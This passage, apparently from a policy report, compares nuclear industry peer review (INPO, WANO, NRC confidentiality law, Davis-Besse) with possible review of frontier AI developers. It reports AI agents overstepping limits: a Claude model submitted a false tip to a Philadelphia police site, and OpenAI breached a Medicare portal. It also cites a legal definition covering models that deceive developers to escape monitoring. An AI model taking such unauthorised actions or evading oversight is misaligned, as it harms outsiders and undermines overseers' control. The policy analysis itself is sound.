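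On paper, this gave each operator a financial reason to watch the others. Trout suggests that they still waited until Three Mile Island to do so because of when payments are due. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, so it costs them nothing in a normal year. NEIL's members, by contrast, pay premiums in advance, and a worse rating raises those premiums straight away.

Optimism about accident risk may have contributed. An official study in 1975 estimated that a reactor's core would suffer serious damage about once in 20,000 years of operation. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is once in 200 years, too remote for most executives to worry about. Trout cites a later study that found insurers' premiums implied a rate of about once in 400 years of operation, or once every four years for the same fleet. Accident records later showed that the insurers' rate was closer to the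 actual one.

Reddy argues the opposite in a short essay on insurance and AI, saying that the shared payments gave operators strong reasons to monitor one another and that INPO emerged partly as a result. The dates fit Trout's account better, since the utilities founded INPO four years after the amendment and nine months after the accident. Pooled liability may still have made them quicker to organise once they had seen that a core could melt. But a law that made AI developers pay for one another's disasters could not be relied on to make them inspect one another beforehand.

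The Price-Anderson Act may also have weakened operators' incentive to prevent a disaster by limiting how much they would have to pay for one. The report *U.S. Nuclear Plants in the 21st Century* calls the act a disincentive for safety.

### Equivalents for frontier developers

Frontier developers have a counterpart for some of these pressures, but most are weaker.

| Pressure on a nuclear operator | Nearest equivalent for a frontier developer |
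|---|---|
| Other chief executives learn its ratings | None, though the heads of the leading developers know one another |
| INPO writes to its directors | A reviewer could write to the developer's directors |
| Its insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for good ratings | New AI insurance policies, mostly for smaller accidents |
| It needs accredited training to meet the regulator's rule easily | None in general use |
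| The NRC can shut its plant | In the EU, regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Co-owners share its losses | Large investors, and customers who can leave |

**Insurance.** Trout found that insurers had begun to sell cover for AI, but only for small and medium accidents that affect a developer's customers. A developer can do without such a policy, but no utility would want to run a reactor uninsured. NEIL protects a costly plant that an accident could destroy, whereas a developer's largest losses would probably be claims from outsiders. A company that cannot pay those claims in full has less reason to insure against them. Reddy adds that nuclear insurers could study stable designs that failed in well-understood ways, whereas AI systems change quickly and there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from. Trout answers that insurers can require particular precautions even when they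 cannot price the risk exactly, just as they require stronger logins before insuring companies against hackers. Trout's answer is reasonable, but such requirements only influence developers that want the cover.

Licensing is the largest gap. The United States does not require developers to hold operating licences for their models, so no agency can suspend one the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The European Union comes closer, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that lost access to that market would lose a good deal of revenue but could still train models and sell them elsewhere.

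Directors can also dismiss a chief executive at an AI company, at least formally. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week after investors and most of the staff objected. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a critical letter to the directors could not get him dismissed. Philadelphia Electric's directors had outside support when they replaced Everett, including from a regulator that had already rejected his company's explanations, whereas the board of an AI developer whose products are selling well would be acting alone.

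The chief executives of the leading AI developers are a small group who follow each other's work closely. But a developer, unlike a utility, could use a rival's poor rating to win customers or recruit the rival's researchers. The rival might also dismiss a low rating as an attempt to slow it down. Researchers may be a better audience for reviews than other chief executives because they can judge the criticism, developers compete hard to hire them, and they can leave for a competitor.

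Utility customers in the 1980s could not choose another supplier, so they gave INPO no leverage. A bank or government department that buys AI could refuse to deal with a developer that had not passed a review. This might become the strongest pressure available without new laws, although buyers have little reason to ask about rare harms to strangers. Large investors, such as Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, resemble Peach Bottom's co-owners, who were liable for part of the fine. Investors can read a confidential report under a private agreement. Most customers cannot, so a developer would have to show them at least the result of the review, and INPO has always avoided that kind of disclosure.

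## Confidential reviews and public accountability

INPO and WANO keep their reviews confidential and regard this as essential to the method. People who live near a plant therefore cannot read the assessments of some of its best-informed examiners. In 1986, for example, people living near Peach Bottom had no right to know that the plant had INPO's lowest rating.

### Who can read the reports

INPO's members agree not to share its reports outside their own companies or use its information for competitive advantage. They are also supposed to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. INPO's chapter in the NRC's 2026 report lists confidentiality as one of six characteristics that make the system work.

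Other operators see only part of the findings. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO posts inspection lessons it considers valuable to the rest of the industry on a private website, after removing the plant's name. The insurer, NEIL, has more access. INPO's chapter states that members have told INPO to make copies of their evaluation reports available to NEIL, whereas the Deepwater Horizon commission described NEIL viewing their ratings.

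INPO and the NRC have had a written agreement since 1982, revised several times. INPO and NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) describes its purpose as the exchange of experience, information and data on safety and security. Under the current version, the NRC receives copies of selected general documents and can use some of INPO's operating data. Its staff can attend sessions of the training accreditation board and, if the operator agrees, watch an evaluation. INPO's summary of the agreement does not mention reports on individual plants. An operator can still show the NRC what INPO has written about it, as Philadelphia Electric did with Pate's letter.

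WANO posts peer review results on a members-only website. A company building its first reactor cannot read them until it joins, although it may need the lessons more than anyone. An operator may share its own results with its regulator, within the limits of WANO's membership rules. The IAEA is more open. Its database of review results cleared for release goes back to 1991, but only people in the nuclear industry can request access.

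Some local campaigners objected to the arrangement early on. Retire Nine Mile One, a group opposed to restarting a reactor in New York State, complained to the NRC that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and that this removed the public scrutiny the law guaranteed.

### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for some of INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records that federal agencies hold. The reports described operating problems at particular plants and analysed their causes, but they were not plant evaluations. INPO had given the NRC copies on condition that it did not release them. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the act, which covers confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else.

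Under a test that the courts had used since 1974, such information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. Nobody argued that INPO would suffer competitive harm, so the case depended largely on whether publication would make plant staff less candid. INPO's analysts encouraged staff to examine their own and their colleagues' mistakes critically. Officials of INPO and the NRC swore that staff would hold back if the public could read the results. Critical Mass replied that staff had more to fear from their employers, who already received the reports.

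In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the NRC. He was persuaded that forced disclosure would turn INPO and the NRC from collaborators into "wary allies", though he thought no number of witnesses could settle in advance whether it would reduce candour.

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed this decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991). The panel found "absolutely no testimony from working-level employees" about whether confidentiality affected what they told INPO. It also could not tell whether staff knew who received the reports. The reports did not name their sources, although an INPO executive said an informed reader could sometimes guess them. The panel sent the case back to the lower court for better evidence.

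The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and made that evidence unnecessary. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), it held by seven votes to four that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public. INPO's reports met that standard. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the 1987 appeal decision that first asked the NRC for proof, dissented. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, so the reports stayed confidential, although no court had found that secrecy made plant staff more candid.

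In 2019 the Supreme Court changed the Exemption 4 test in a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the government how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court dropped the 1974 requirement of substantial competitive harm and saw no good reason for "confidential" to mean one thing for information given voluntarily and another for information the government demands. Information is now exempt at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

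Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would have kept a weaker test of harm. The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises his opinion as requiring that release cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment.

Under the 1992 rule, INPO's reports were protected from release because INPO gave them to the NRC voluntarily. If the NRC had compelled utilities to submit them, it could have withheld them only by showing that publication would do harm. Today it could compel them, promise to keep them private and probably still refuse to release them. Under Justice Department guidance, however, companies normally cannot claim that information is confidential if the agency told them in advance that it would publish it. A federal agency that collected peer reviews of AI developers would therefore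 need to decide at the start which parts to publish, because the public would have little chance of obtaining the rest later.

### Does secrecy make reviews better?

The case for secrecy rests on three premises:

1. Staff speak freely only if the reports stay private.
2. Candid conversations reveal problems that reviewers would otherwise miss.
3. Publication would lead to lawsuits and public relations, and operators would defend themselves instead of learning.

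Aviation provides the best evidence against the claim that people will report mistakes candidly only if their reports stay secret. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. People still file reports knowing that strangers may read them. They seem to need protection from blame, which does not always require secrecy.

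Plant reviews are harder to make anonymous. If a published report criticised the planning of repairs at a named plant, everyone who worked there would know who had planned them. The aviation example is therefore a good argument for publishing reports of individual events, but a weaker one for publishing peer reviews.

The second premise is partly right. The 1991 judges accepted that INPO's analyses were valuable to the NRC because they included candid opinions from people other than those who wrote the operators' official event reports. But the official reports, which the NRC already made public, contained much the same facts, and the candid opinions mostly helped to explain why an event had happened.

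Confidentiality also did not lead the staff at Peach Bottom to disclose the most important facts, since the sleeping operators first appear in INPO's record in connection with the NRC's shutdown order.

The third premise has better support. Lawyers for anyone suing an operator would search a published review for admissions, and the operator would have reason to dispute every sentence. Wahlström and colleagues thought that publication had made the wording of the IAEA's reviews more diplomatic, which is a milder form of the same effect. But governments still ask for these reviews, so publication has not made them useless.

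The law can also limit how published reports are used in lawsuits. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, but Congress has barred people who sue for damages from using the Board's conclusions as evidence. In the Critical Mass case, the district judge compared INPO's reports to the discussions of hospital committees that review doctors' work. Courts have sometimes kept those discussions private while leaving the records of a patient's treatment available. A similar rule for nuclear plants would protect what reviewers said about their peers without hiding what happened. But INPO's members are asked to keep INPO documents out of litigation altogether, so people harmed by an accident might never learn that reviewers had warned the operator.

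The three premises justify keeping reviewers' notes and staff interviews private. They give less reason to hide an operator's failure to fix a serious problem on time. INPO could publish the names of plants with overdue corrections without revealing what employees told reviewers. Operators would probably argue harder over the deadlines, but the public would have some way to know when private pressure had failed.

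### Four kinds of information about AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers send different information to different readers. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, accidents and safeguards, but only governments would receive details of how developers train and use their models. Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which would discourage them from relying on others' reports. The general public is not among the recipients. The proposal is a good starting point, but a peer-review body would need to divide the information a little differently.

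**Trade secrets** include training methods, unreleased designs and the composition of training data. A peer body could keep these private with little harm to the public, and would often have to withhold them from its reviewers' employers too. But developers might apply the label to anything unflattering. Breyer's distinction would help, since a method that a competitor could copy is a trade secret, whereas a memo showing that managers cut short a safety test is mainly an embarrassment. Kolt and colleagues concede that some information falls on both sides of the line they draw, because a technique for making a model behave safely may also make it more capable.

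If testers find that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a peer body should keep the prompts and answers private, because publishing them would help the people the testers want to stop. But it should not hide that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because governments may need to prepare and other developers may soon have similar models. Customers also have an interest in knowing which safeguards the developer has added.

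The case for secrecy is weakest for incidents. The people affected need to know what happened so that they can protect themselves or correct the damage. Other developers need to know enough to look for the same fault, even after a near miss that harmed nobody. A peer body could publish the facts while keeping opinions private, much as hospitals do. The private material would include conversations in which engineers explained how they had missed the problem.

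Management failings, such as supervisors who ignore shortcuts or executives who overrule the safety team, are closest to what INPO looks for. Reviewers probably need privacy to learn about these failings, and a company deserves a chance to correct them, but the privacy should end if the company doesn't. A workable rule would give the developer a deadline, inform a regulator if the developer missed it, and publish the failure if the developer still had not fixed it. INPO could rely on the NRC for the second step, but an AI review body without a regulator behind it would have a stronger reason to publish.

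### What developers must already disclose

A private body cannot promise to keep confidential what the law requires its members to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both impose reporting duties. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting their obligations under the AI Act.

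| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Information about their safety protocols | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
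| What they report to government | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a full safety report on each covered model |

The two state laws could still change. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI and, in a December 2025 executive order, instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

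These laws divide information in a similar way to the nuclear system. Developers publish general descriptions of how they manage risk, but they report incidents to officials. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain what kind of information they removed. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so the public may not learn whether a particular company has had an accident, although the state is due to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

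The definition of an incident is narrow too. California's covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most weaknesses a peer reviewer would find, such as an understaffed safety team, fall outside the definition. A peer body could therefore investigate management failings without breaking any reporting deadline, but the public would have no legal right to hear about them.

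### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the incidents' overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

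The disclosure laws would probably not have required Anthropic to tell anyone about the incident. Nobody was hurt, and a stray tip is far from the catastrophes that California's law covers. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU code mainly covers deaths, serious damage and major security breaches. If the incident had met one of these definitions, the report would have gone to a state emergency office or a European regulator, not necessarily to the police in Philadelphia.

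A confidential peer body that followed INPO's practice would have analysed the incident, removed the names and sent the lesson to its members. Other developers could then have checked whether their own models were able to submit forms on live websites during tests. But the police department was not a member, so it would have heard nothing. Nor would anyone whom a false tip might accuse, or the families of murder victims, who have an interest in detectives not wasting time on invented leads. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal raised the same problem on a larger scale, because the Australian government ran the site and learned of the breach only months later.

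Part of the two-month delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic had detected the action, so secrecy does not explain all of it. Peer reviewers could help developers detect such actions sooner by asking how they monitor their models' activity on outside websites and how long it takes someone to read the logs. Those questions are easier to answer honestly in private.

Once a developer knows its model has affected someone, it has little reason to delay telling them. Telling a police department that a model's tip was false, for example, would not reveal what an engineer said about a colleague, so it would not make staff less willing to talk to reviewers. A peer body could make prompt notice a condition of membership. The rule would need a threshold, because an agent may visit thousands of websites and most owners do not want a letter about each visit. A reasonable rule would require notice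 of any unauthorised access and any false information that someone might act on.

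## Whether peer review made nuclear plants safer

INPO's supporters often point out that the United States has had no nuclear accident like Three Mile Island since the utilities founded INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that today's safety and reliability are "possible because of what INPO does". His statement combines three claims: US plants became safer after 1979, INPO caused part of the improvement, and INPO did so through peer review rather than through its work on training or shared operating experience. The evidence is good for the first claim, suggestive for the second and thin for the third.

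### The record since 1979

No US power reactor core has melted since Three Mile Island. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). Before the accident, insurers' premiums implied one case of serious core damage every 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the country would have had about eleven more cases by now, so the risk is almost certainly lower than the premiums implied.

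A record of 4,500 reactor-years without a core melt is too short to show how much the risk has fallen. Even at a steady rate of one core melt in 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none over that period. A reform that cut the risk from one in 5,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000 would not be detectable in the accident record.

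Researchers therefore count less serious events that happen often enough to compare. The most useful is the unplanned outage, when a fault forces a running reactor to shut down. Most unplanned outages begin with a scram, the sudden insertion of the control rods to stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and tests safety systems that may fail. Operators who see many scrams may also become careless about emergency procedures.

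David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, studied all 47 reactors above a minimum size that had entered commercial service before 1976. They recorded 5,349 operating runs, the periods between one outage and the next. The annual rates and the time spent running in this table are calculated from their counts.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
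| Unplanned outages per reactor per calendar year | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Unplanned outages per year of actual running | 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Share of the time that reactors were running | 75% | 66% | 67% |

Outages that began with an operator's error fell fastest, from about one per reactor per year before the Three Mile Island accident to about one every four or five years by the late 1980s. This fits the heavy spending on training after the accident.

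Serious events continued under peer review. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's head of research, told a safety workshop that his staff had studied 37 of the most important events from 1992 to 1997. Human factors contributed to many of them, and some plants had repeated earlier errors (NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 503rd Meeting* (2003)).

Supporters also cite the capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the US average rose from 48 percent in 1971 to about 90 percent in the decade to 2010. But 1971 is a poor starting point because it was eight years before the accident, when the fleet was small and new. The 47 reactors in the table also ran for less of the time in INPO's first decade than before it. Much of the gain came later. Tsai's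 *Electricity Market Restructuring and Investment in Nuclear Power Generation* reports that nuclear output rose by 30 percent between 1991 and 2009, although six reactors closed early in 1997 and 1998. Modifications that let existing reactors run at higher power account for at most about a quarter of that rise. Competition in electricity markets in those years also gave many owners a strong reason to keep plants running.

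None of these figures directly measures the risk of a catastrophe. Before the accident, Unit 1 at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage among the 47 reactors, a quarter of the average. Yet it had the same valve flaw as its twin, Unit 2, which melted.

### Whether INPO caused the improvement

Raw counts can mislead, because a reactor is more likely to fail just after a long repair and cannot fail while shut down. David and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of an unplanned outage at any given point in a reactor's run. They adjusted for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the last shutdown and whether the reactor was in its first year. By this measure, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than before the accident, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91.

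The three researchers could not say definitively how much of this fall the reforms after the accident caused, but they thought two patterns made it plausible that the reforms played a major role. Plants normally improve as their staff gain experience, but the gains slow after about ten years. These plants improved faster in their second decade, when the reforms would have begun to take full effect. The riskiest plants also improved most, as one would expect if INPO and the NRC had concentrated on them. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk.

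The worst plants might have improved only because they had been unlucky before and drifted back towards the average. David and colleagues replied that the best plants should then have got worse, and they did not. This is a good answer, but it only supports the view that something changed at the weak plants. It doesn't show that INPO caused the change, and the study's own summary refers to "NRC-led efforts".

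The NRC also tightened its oversight at the same time. Its action plan after the Three Mile Island accident required better control rooms and more training, and its inspectors visited more often. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years, which gave the owners of other weak plants good reason to improve. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treated the accident as a natural experiment in stricter regulation by the NRC and by the state commissions that decide which costs utilities can recover. The average refuelling outage grew from 8 weeks to more than 14, which gave plants more time for maintenance and probably prevented some later breakdowns.

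In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper (2012), an economic analyst at Vermont Law School, gives a more critical account. He stresses the NRC's tougher enforcement and lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the flaws that accident reviews keep finding. He also found that safety problems often prompted owners to reconsider whether a plant was worth running. If weak plants close, the fleet's average improves even if no remaining plant does.

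Other changes also contributed to the improvement. Better instruments caused fewer false alarms, and therefore fewer scrams. A few large companies bought up many of the plants. Owners also had a financial incentive, since the 27 reactors that improved significantly together saved about $48 million a year on replacement power.

The usual way to separate such causes, comparing plants that joined a programme with plants that did not, is impossible here because every US utility that was operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980. Comparing US plants with those in other countries would not separate the causes either, because regulators, reactors and electricity markets also differed.

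The work of the NRC and INPO overlaps so much in some areas that it may not make sense to credit them separately. Both tried to reduce scrams, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how both worked to spread lessons from operating experience after 1979. US utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and they increased their training staff eightfold in the decade after the accident, while the number of plants grew by only two-thirds. The NRC required better training, but INPO's accreditation became the usual way to meet that requirement. Together they probably produced much of the improvement, but nobody knows how safety would have changed with only one of them.

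The 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) master's thesis that Camacho cites in INPO's favour does not fill the gap. In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) built a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and the plants, and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports the result as fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a simulation calculates what would happen if plants learned from one another as the modeller assumes. It can show that the explanation is coherent, but not that real plants learned that way.

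### Whether peer review was the part that mattered

Even if INPO caused much of the improvement in safety, its peer reviews may have contributed little. In the same few years that it built up peer review, INPO also built up programmes to share operating experience, accredit training and help plants with recurring equipment faults. Khan's simulation is mainly about the exchange of information, so it is better evidence for sharing operating experience than for sending review teams. The sharp fall in operators' errors could equally be due to training simulators and better courses.

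The best statistical hint in favour of peer review is that a reactor's outage risk seems to depend heavily on the quality of the company running it. David and colleagues compared reactors that shared a site and a utility. In ten of the eleven groups, the reactors did not differ significantly in outage risk or in how it changed. Reactors of similar design and age differed much more when different utilities ran them. A peer review examines the quality of the company more directly than a training course or an event report does.

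Reviewers can also find problems that don't show up in the statistics. At Peach Bottom Unit 3, the risk of an unplanned outage in 1980–85 was a little over half its earlier level, so by that measure the plant seemed to be improving. But INPO's reviewers found weak supervision there in December 1984, more than two years before the NRC shut the plant down.

Stronger tests are possible in principle. If INPO released its old ratings and the dates of its visits, researchers could check whether low-rated plants had more trouble later, and whether plants improved after a visit by more than their earlier trend would predict. Researchers could also study INPO's switch to less frequent full reviews, though INPO increased its monitoring over the same period. WANO took eighteen years to review every plant once, so researchers could compare plants reviewed early with those reviewed late. However, the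 early plants volunteered and may already have been better run.

AI developers could avoid this problem if they set up a review body. Since the body would have too few staff to review everyone at once, it could draw lots for the order of the first visits and decide beforehand what to measure, such as how quickly each developer detects its models' unauthorised actions. The result would be rough with only a handful of developers, but the comparison would still be fairer than any that exists for INPO.

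### Davis-Besse

The hardest case for INPO's defenders is Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped to one side and they found a cavity beside it covering 20 to 30 square inches. Cooling water leaking through the crack had left boric acid, which had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, never meant to hold the reactor's pressure, was still containing it. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

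GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant the most serious safety issue in the US industry since Three Mile Island. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, NRC inspectors found that signs of the corrosion went back at least to 1998 and that the operator, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to spot it.

US owners' groups and the NRC shared FirstEnergy's mistake, which the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* traces back about ten years. After a French plant found a cracked nozzle in 1991, the owners' groups studied the danger and concluded that staff on routine inspections would notice acid damage long before it became serious. The NRC agreed in 1993. Yet tests had indicated that acid from leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure could remove about four inches of steel a year. Some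 NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

In 2001, after several nozzles at another plant had cracked badly, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its spring refuelling outage. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up on what they already knew.

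INPO existed largely to prevent that kind of failure. Its evaluations of Davis-Besse during the years of acid corrosion are not public, but an earlier one, from January 1993, became public. Public Citizen, the parent organisation of the Critical Mass Energy Project, compared INPO's evaluations with the NRC's at 56 facilities and argued that the two often disagreed. A senator from Ohio asked the NRC to explain, and in April 1994 its chairman, Ivan Selin, sent him a detailed review of the Davis-Besse evaluation.

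INPO's team had reported five findings:

- Operating crews showed weak teamwork and communication in some simulated emergencies.
- The plant reported equipment failures to INPO's database late, or not at all.
- The plant had not reliably established how accurately it measured workers' radiation doses.
- Many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of earlier overexposures at other plants.
- The plant qualified radiation workers without properly testing their practical skills.

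The executive summary listed only strengths and mentioned none of them. Two of the five, the late reports and the technicians' ignorance of past overexposures, concerned learning from experience, the weakness the task force found nine years later. The connection is weak, because neither involved acid or the reactor vessel, and the first known signs of corrosion came five years after the visit. But an executive who read only the summary would have had no reason to ask whether the plant was slow to learn from others.

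The NRC also rated Davis-Besse highly, judging its maintenance and engineering "superior" in 1997, and Selin's review found that INPO and the NRC broadly agreed. Selin's staff also found that the NRC supervisor who should have read INPO's report had not, and that the same had happened at other sites. Two sets of examiners provide less protection than they appear to if they share assumptions and do not always read each other's work.

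INPO reviewed its own performance after the discovery. In December 2004 its president, Alfred Tollison, wrote to the NRC's chairman that INPO needed to "better recognize and more openly address" problems with safety culture, including excessive pressure to keep producing power. "More openly" suggests that INPO's staff had sometimes seen such problems but not raised them frankly enough, though the letter gives no examples.

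The main result was a new standard, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which INPO issued in draft in November 2003 and in final form a year later. Under the standard, companies should consider safety culture when they choose managers, and staff should remember that a plant can fail in ways nobody has yet predicted. The second point applies to Davis-Besse, where everyone had relied on the same prediction.

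It is harder to tell whether the standard works. At the 2003 workshop, George Apostolakis, a member of the NRC's safety advisory committee, said he still did not know what a good or a bad safety culture was. Thadani said the NRC had once tried to include organisational factors in its estimates of accident risk, but had dropped the research as too difficult. Tollison's letter lists dozens of ways that members had used the draft. For example, one plant surveyed about 150 employees, and one company's head of nuclear operations compared its culture with the principles and briefed the directors. Members seem to have taken the draft seriously, but the letter's list includes no evidence that their plants had become less likely to overlook a similar hole.

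## What happened when Japan, the chemical industry and the oil industry tried the model

Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so the best comparisons come from attempts at self-policing elsewhere. Each lacked something that INPO has. Japan's nuclear operators had peer reviews but little to enforce them. The chemical industry had a code of conduct but went more than a decade without compulsory outside checks. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US offshore oil industry cited INPO as a model but built a much weaker system.

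### Japan's two institutes

In September 1999 workers at a fuel-processing plant in Tokaimura accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died. Japanese nuclear companies responded with a network whose members reviewed one another's sites. In 2005 the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI) took over this work and also analysed operating experience.

JANTI could recommend improvements but could not make its members adopt them. The power to do so would probably not have prevented the Fukushima accident, because outside reviewers there focused on working practices rather than the tsunami risk.

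Japan's nuclear industry replaced JANTI in November 2012 with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which follows INPO more closely. JANSI reports its findings to the operators' chief executives, who have promised to act on its recommendations. It also rates plants so that the executives can compare them, but it still cannot close a plant.

The government made the larger change two months earlier, when it took nuclear regulation away from the industry ministry and gave it to an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. Reactors had to meet the new regulator's standards before they could restart. JANSI therefore works beside a strong regulator, as INPO always has. It is hard to say what JANSI has added, because the two reforms came so close together and most Japanese reactors then stood idle for years. The regulator made the best-known intervention since then in 2021, when it barred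 TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's largest plant. The ban followed security failures, including an employee entering the control room on a colleague's identity card. It prevented a restart until the regulator lifted it in December 2023, while any pressure JANSI put on TEPCO was private.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, a US company. Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promise to follow codes on matters such as preventing accidents and reducing pollution.

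Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the US programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members' plants improved no faster than other plants, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since a firm can join for the sake of its reputation and change little.

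The Deepwater Horizon commission gave a more favourable account. It noted that the association can expel members, and cited research that credited the programme's success to informal pressure, with executives from leading firms confronting laggards at industry meetings. That pressure depends on knowing which firms are lagging, and in the 1990s members mostly assessed their own progress. At INPO's yearly meeting, by contrast, utility executives hear ratings from people who have inspected the plants.

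Pollution is also an imperfect guide to accidents, which matter more for the comparison with nuclear power. In two papers published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside the programme, but that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers allowed for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. If both are right, members may have worked hardest to prevent the accidents that attract publicity and hurt the whole industry.

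In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and King studied the industry's shared reputation by measuring how other chemical companies' share prices moved when one company had an accident. The losses to other companies from such accidents grew after Bhopal and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. Accidents at participating companies, in particular, did less harm to the rest of the industry.

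In the pollution study, members' pollution improved no faster than other companies' during the years when investors were becoming less worried about the industry. The accident study suggests that investors may have had good reason to worry less, but a self-policing body could also reassure outsiders without making anyone safer, which would weaken the pressure that led companies to create it.

In the mid-2000s the US association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so a company was no longer the only judge of its own compliance. It is less clear whether certification reduced pollution or accidents. Auditors check that a company has a system for managing risks, which is easier to establish than whether the system works. Firms that disliked the audits could leave the association, which complicates any comparison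 of members before and after certification. The studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cover the years before certification, so they are not evidence against the revised programme.

### What the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and it took three months to control the well. BP had designed the well, Transocean ran the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. About five weeks before the explosion, outside reviewers working for Transocean had surveyed the crew and found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", but their assessment did not prevent the mistakes that led to the accident.

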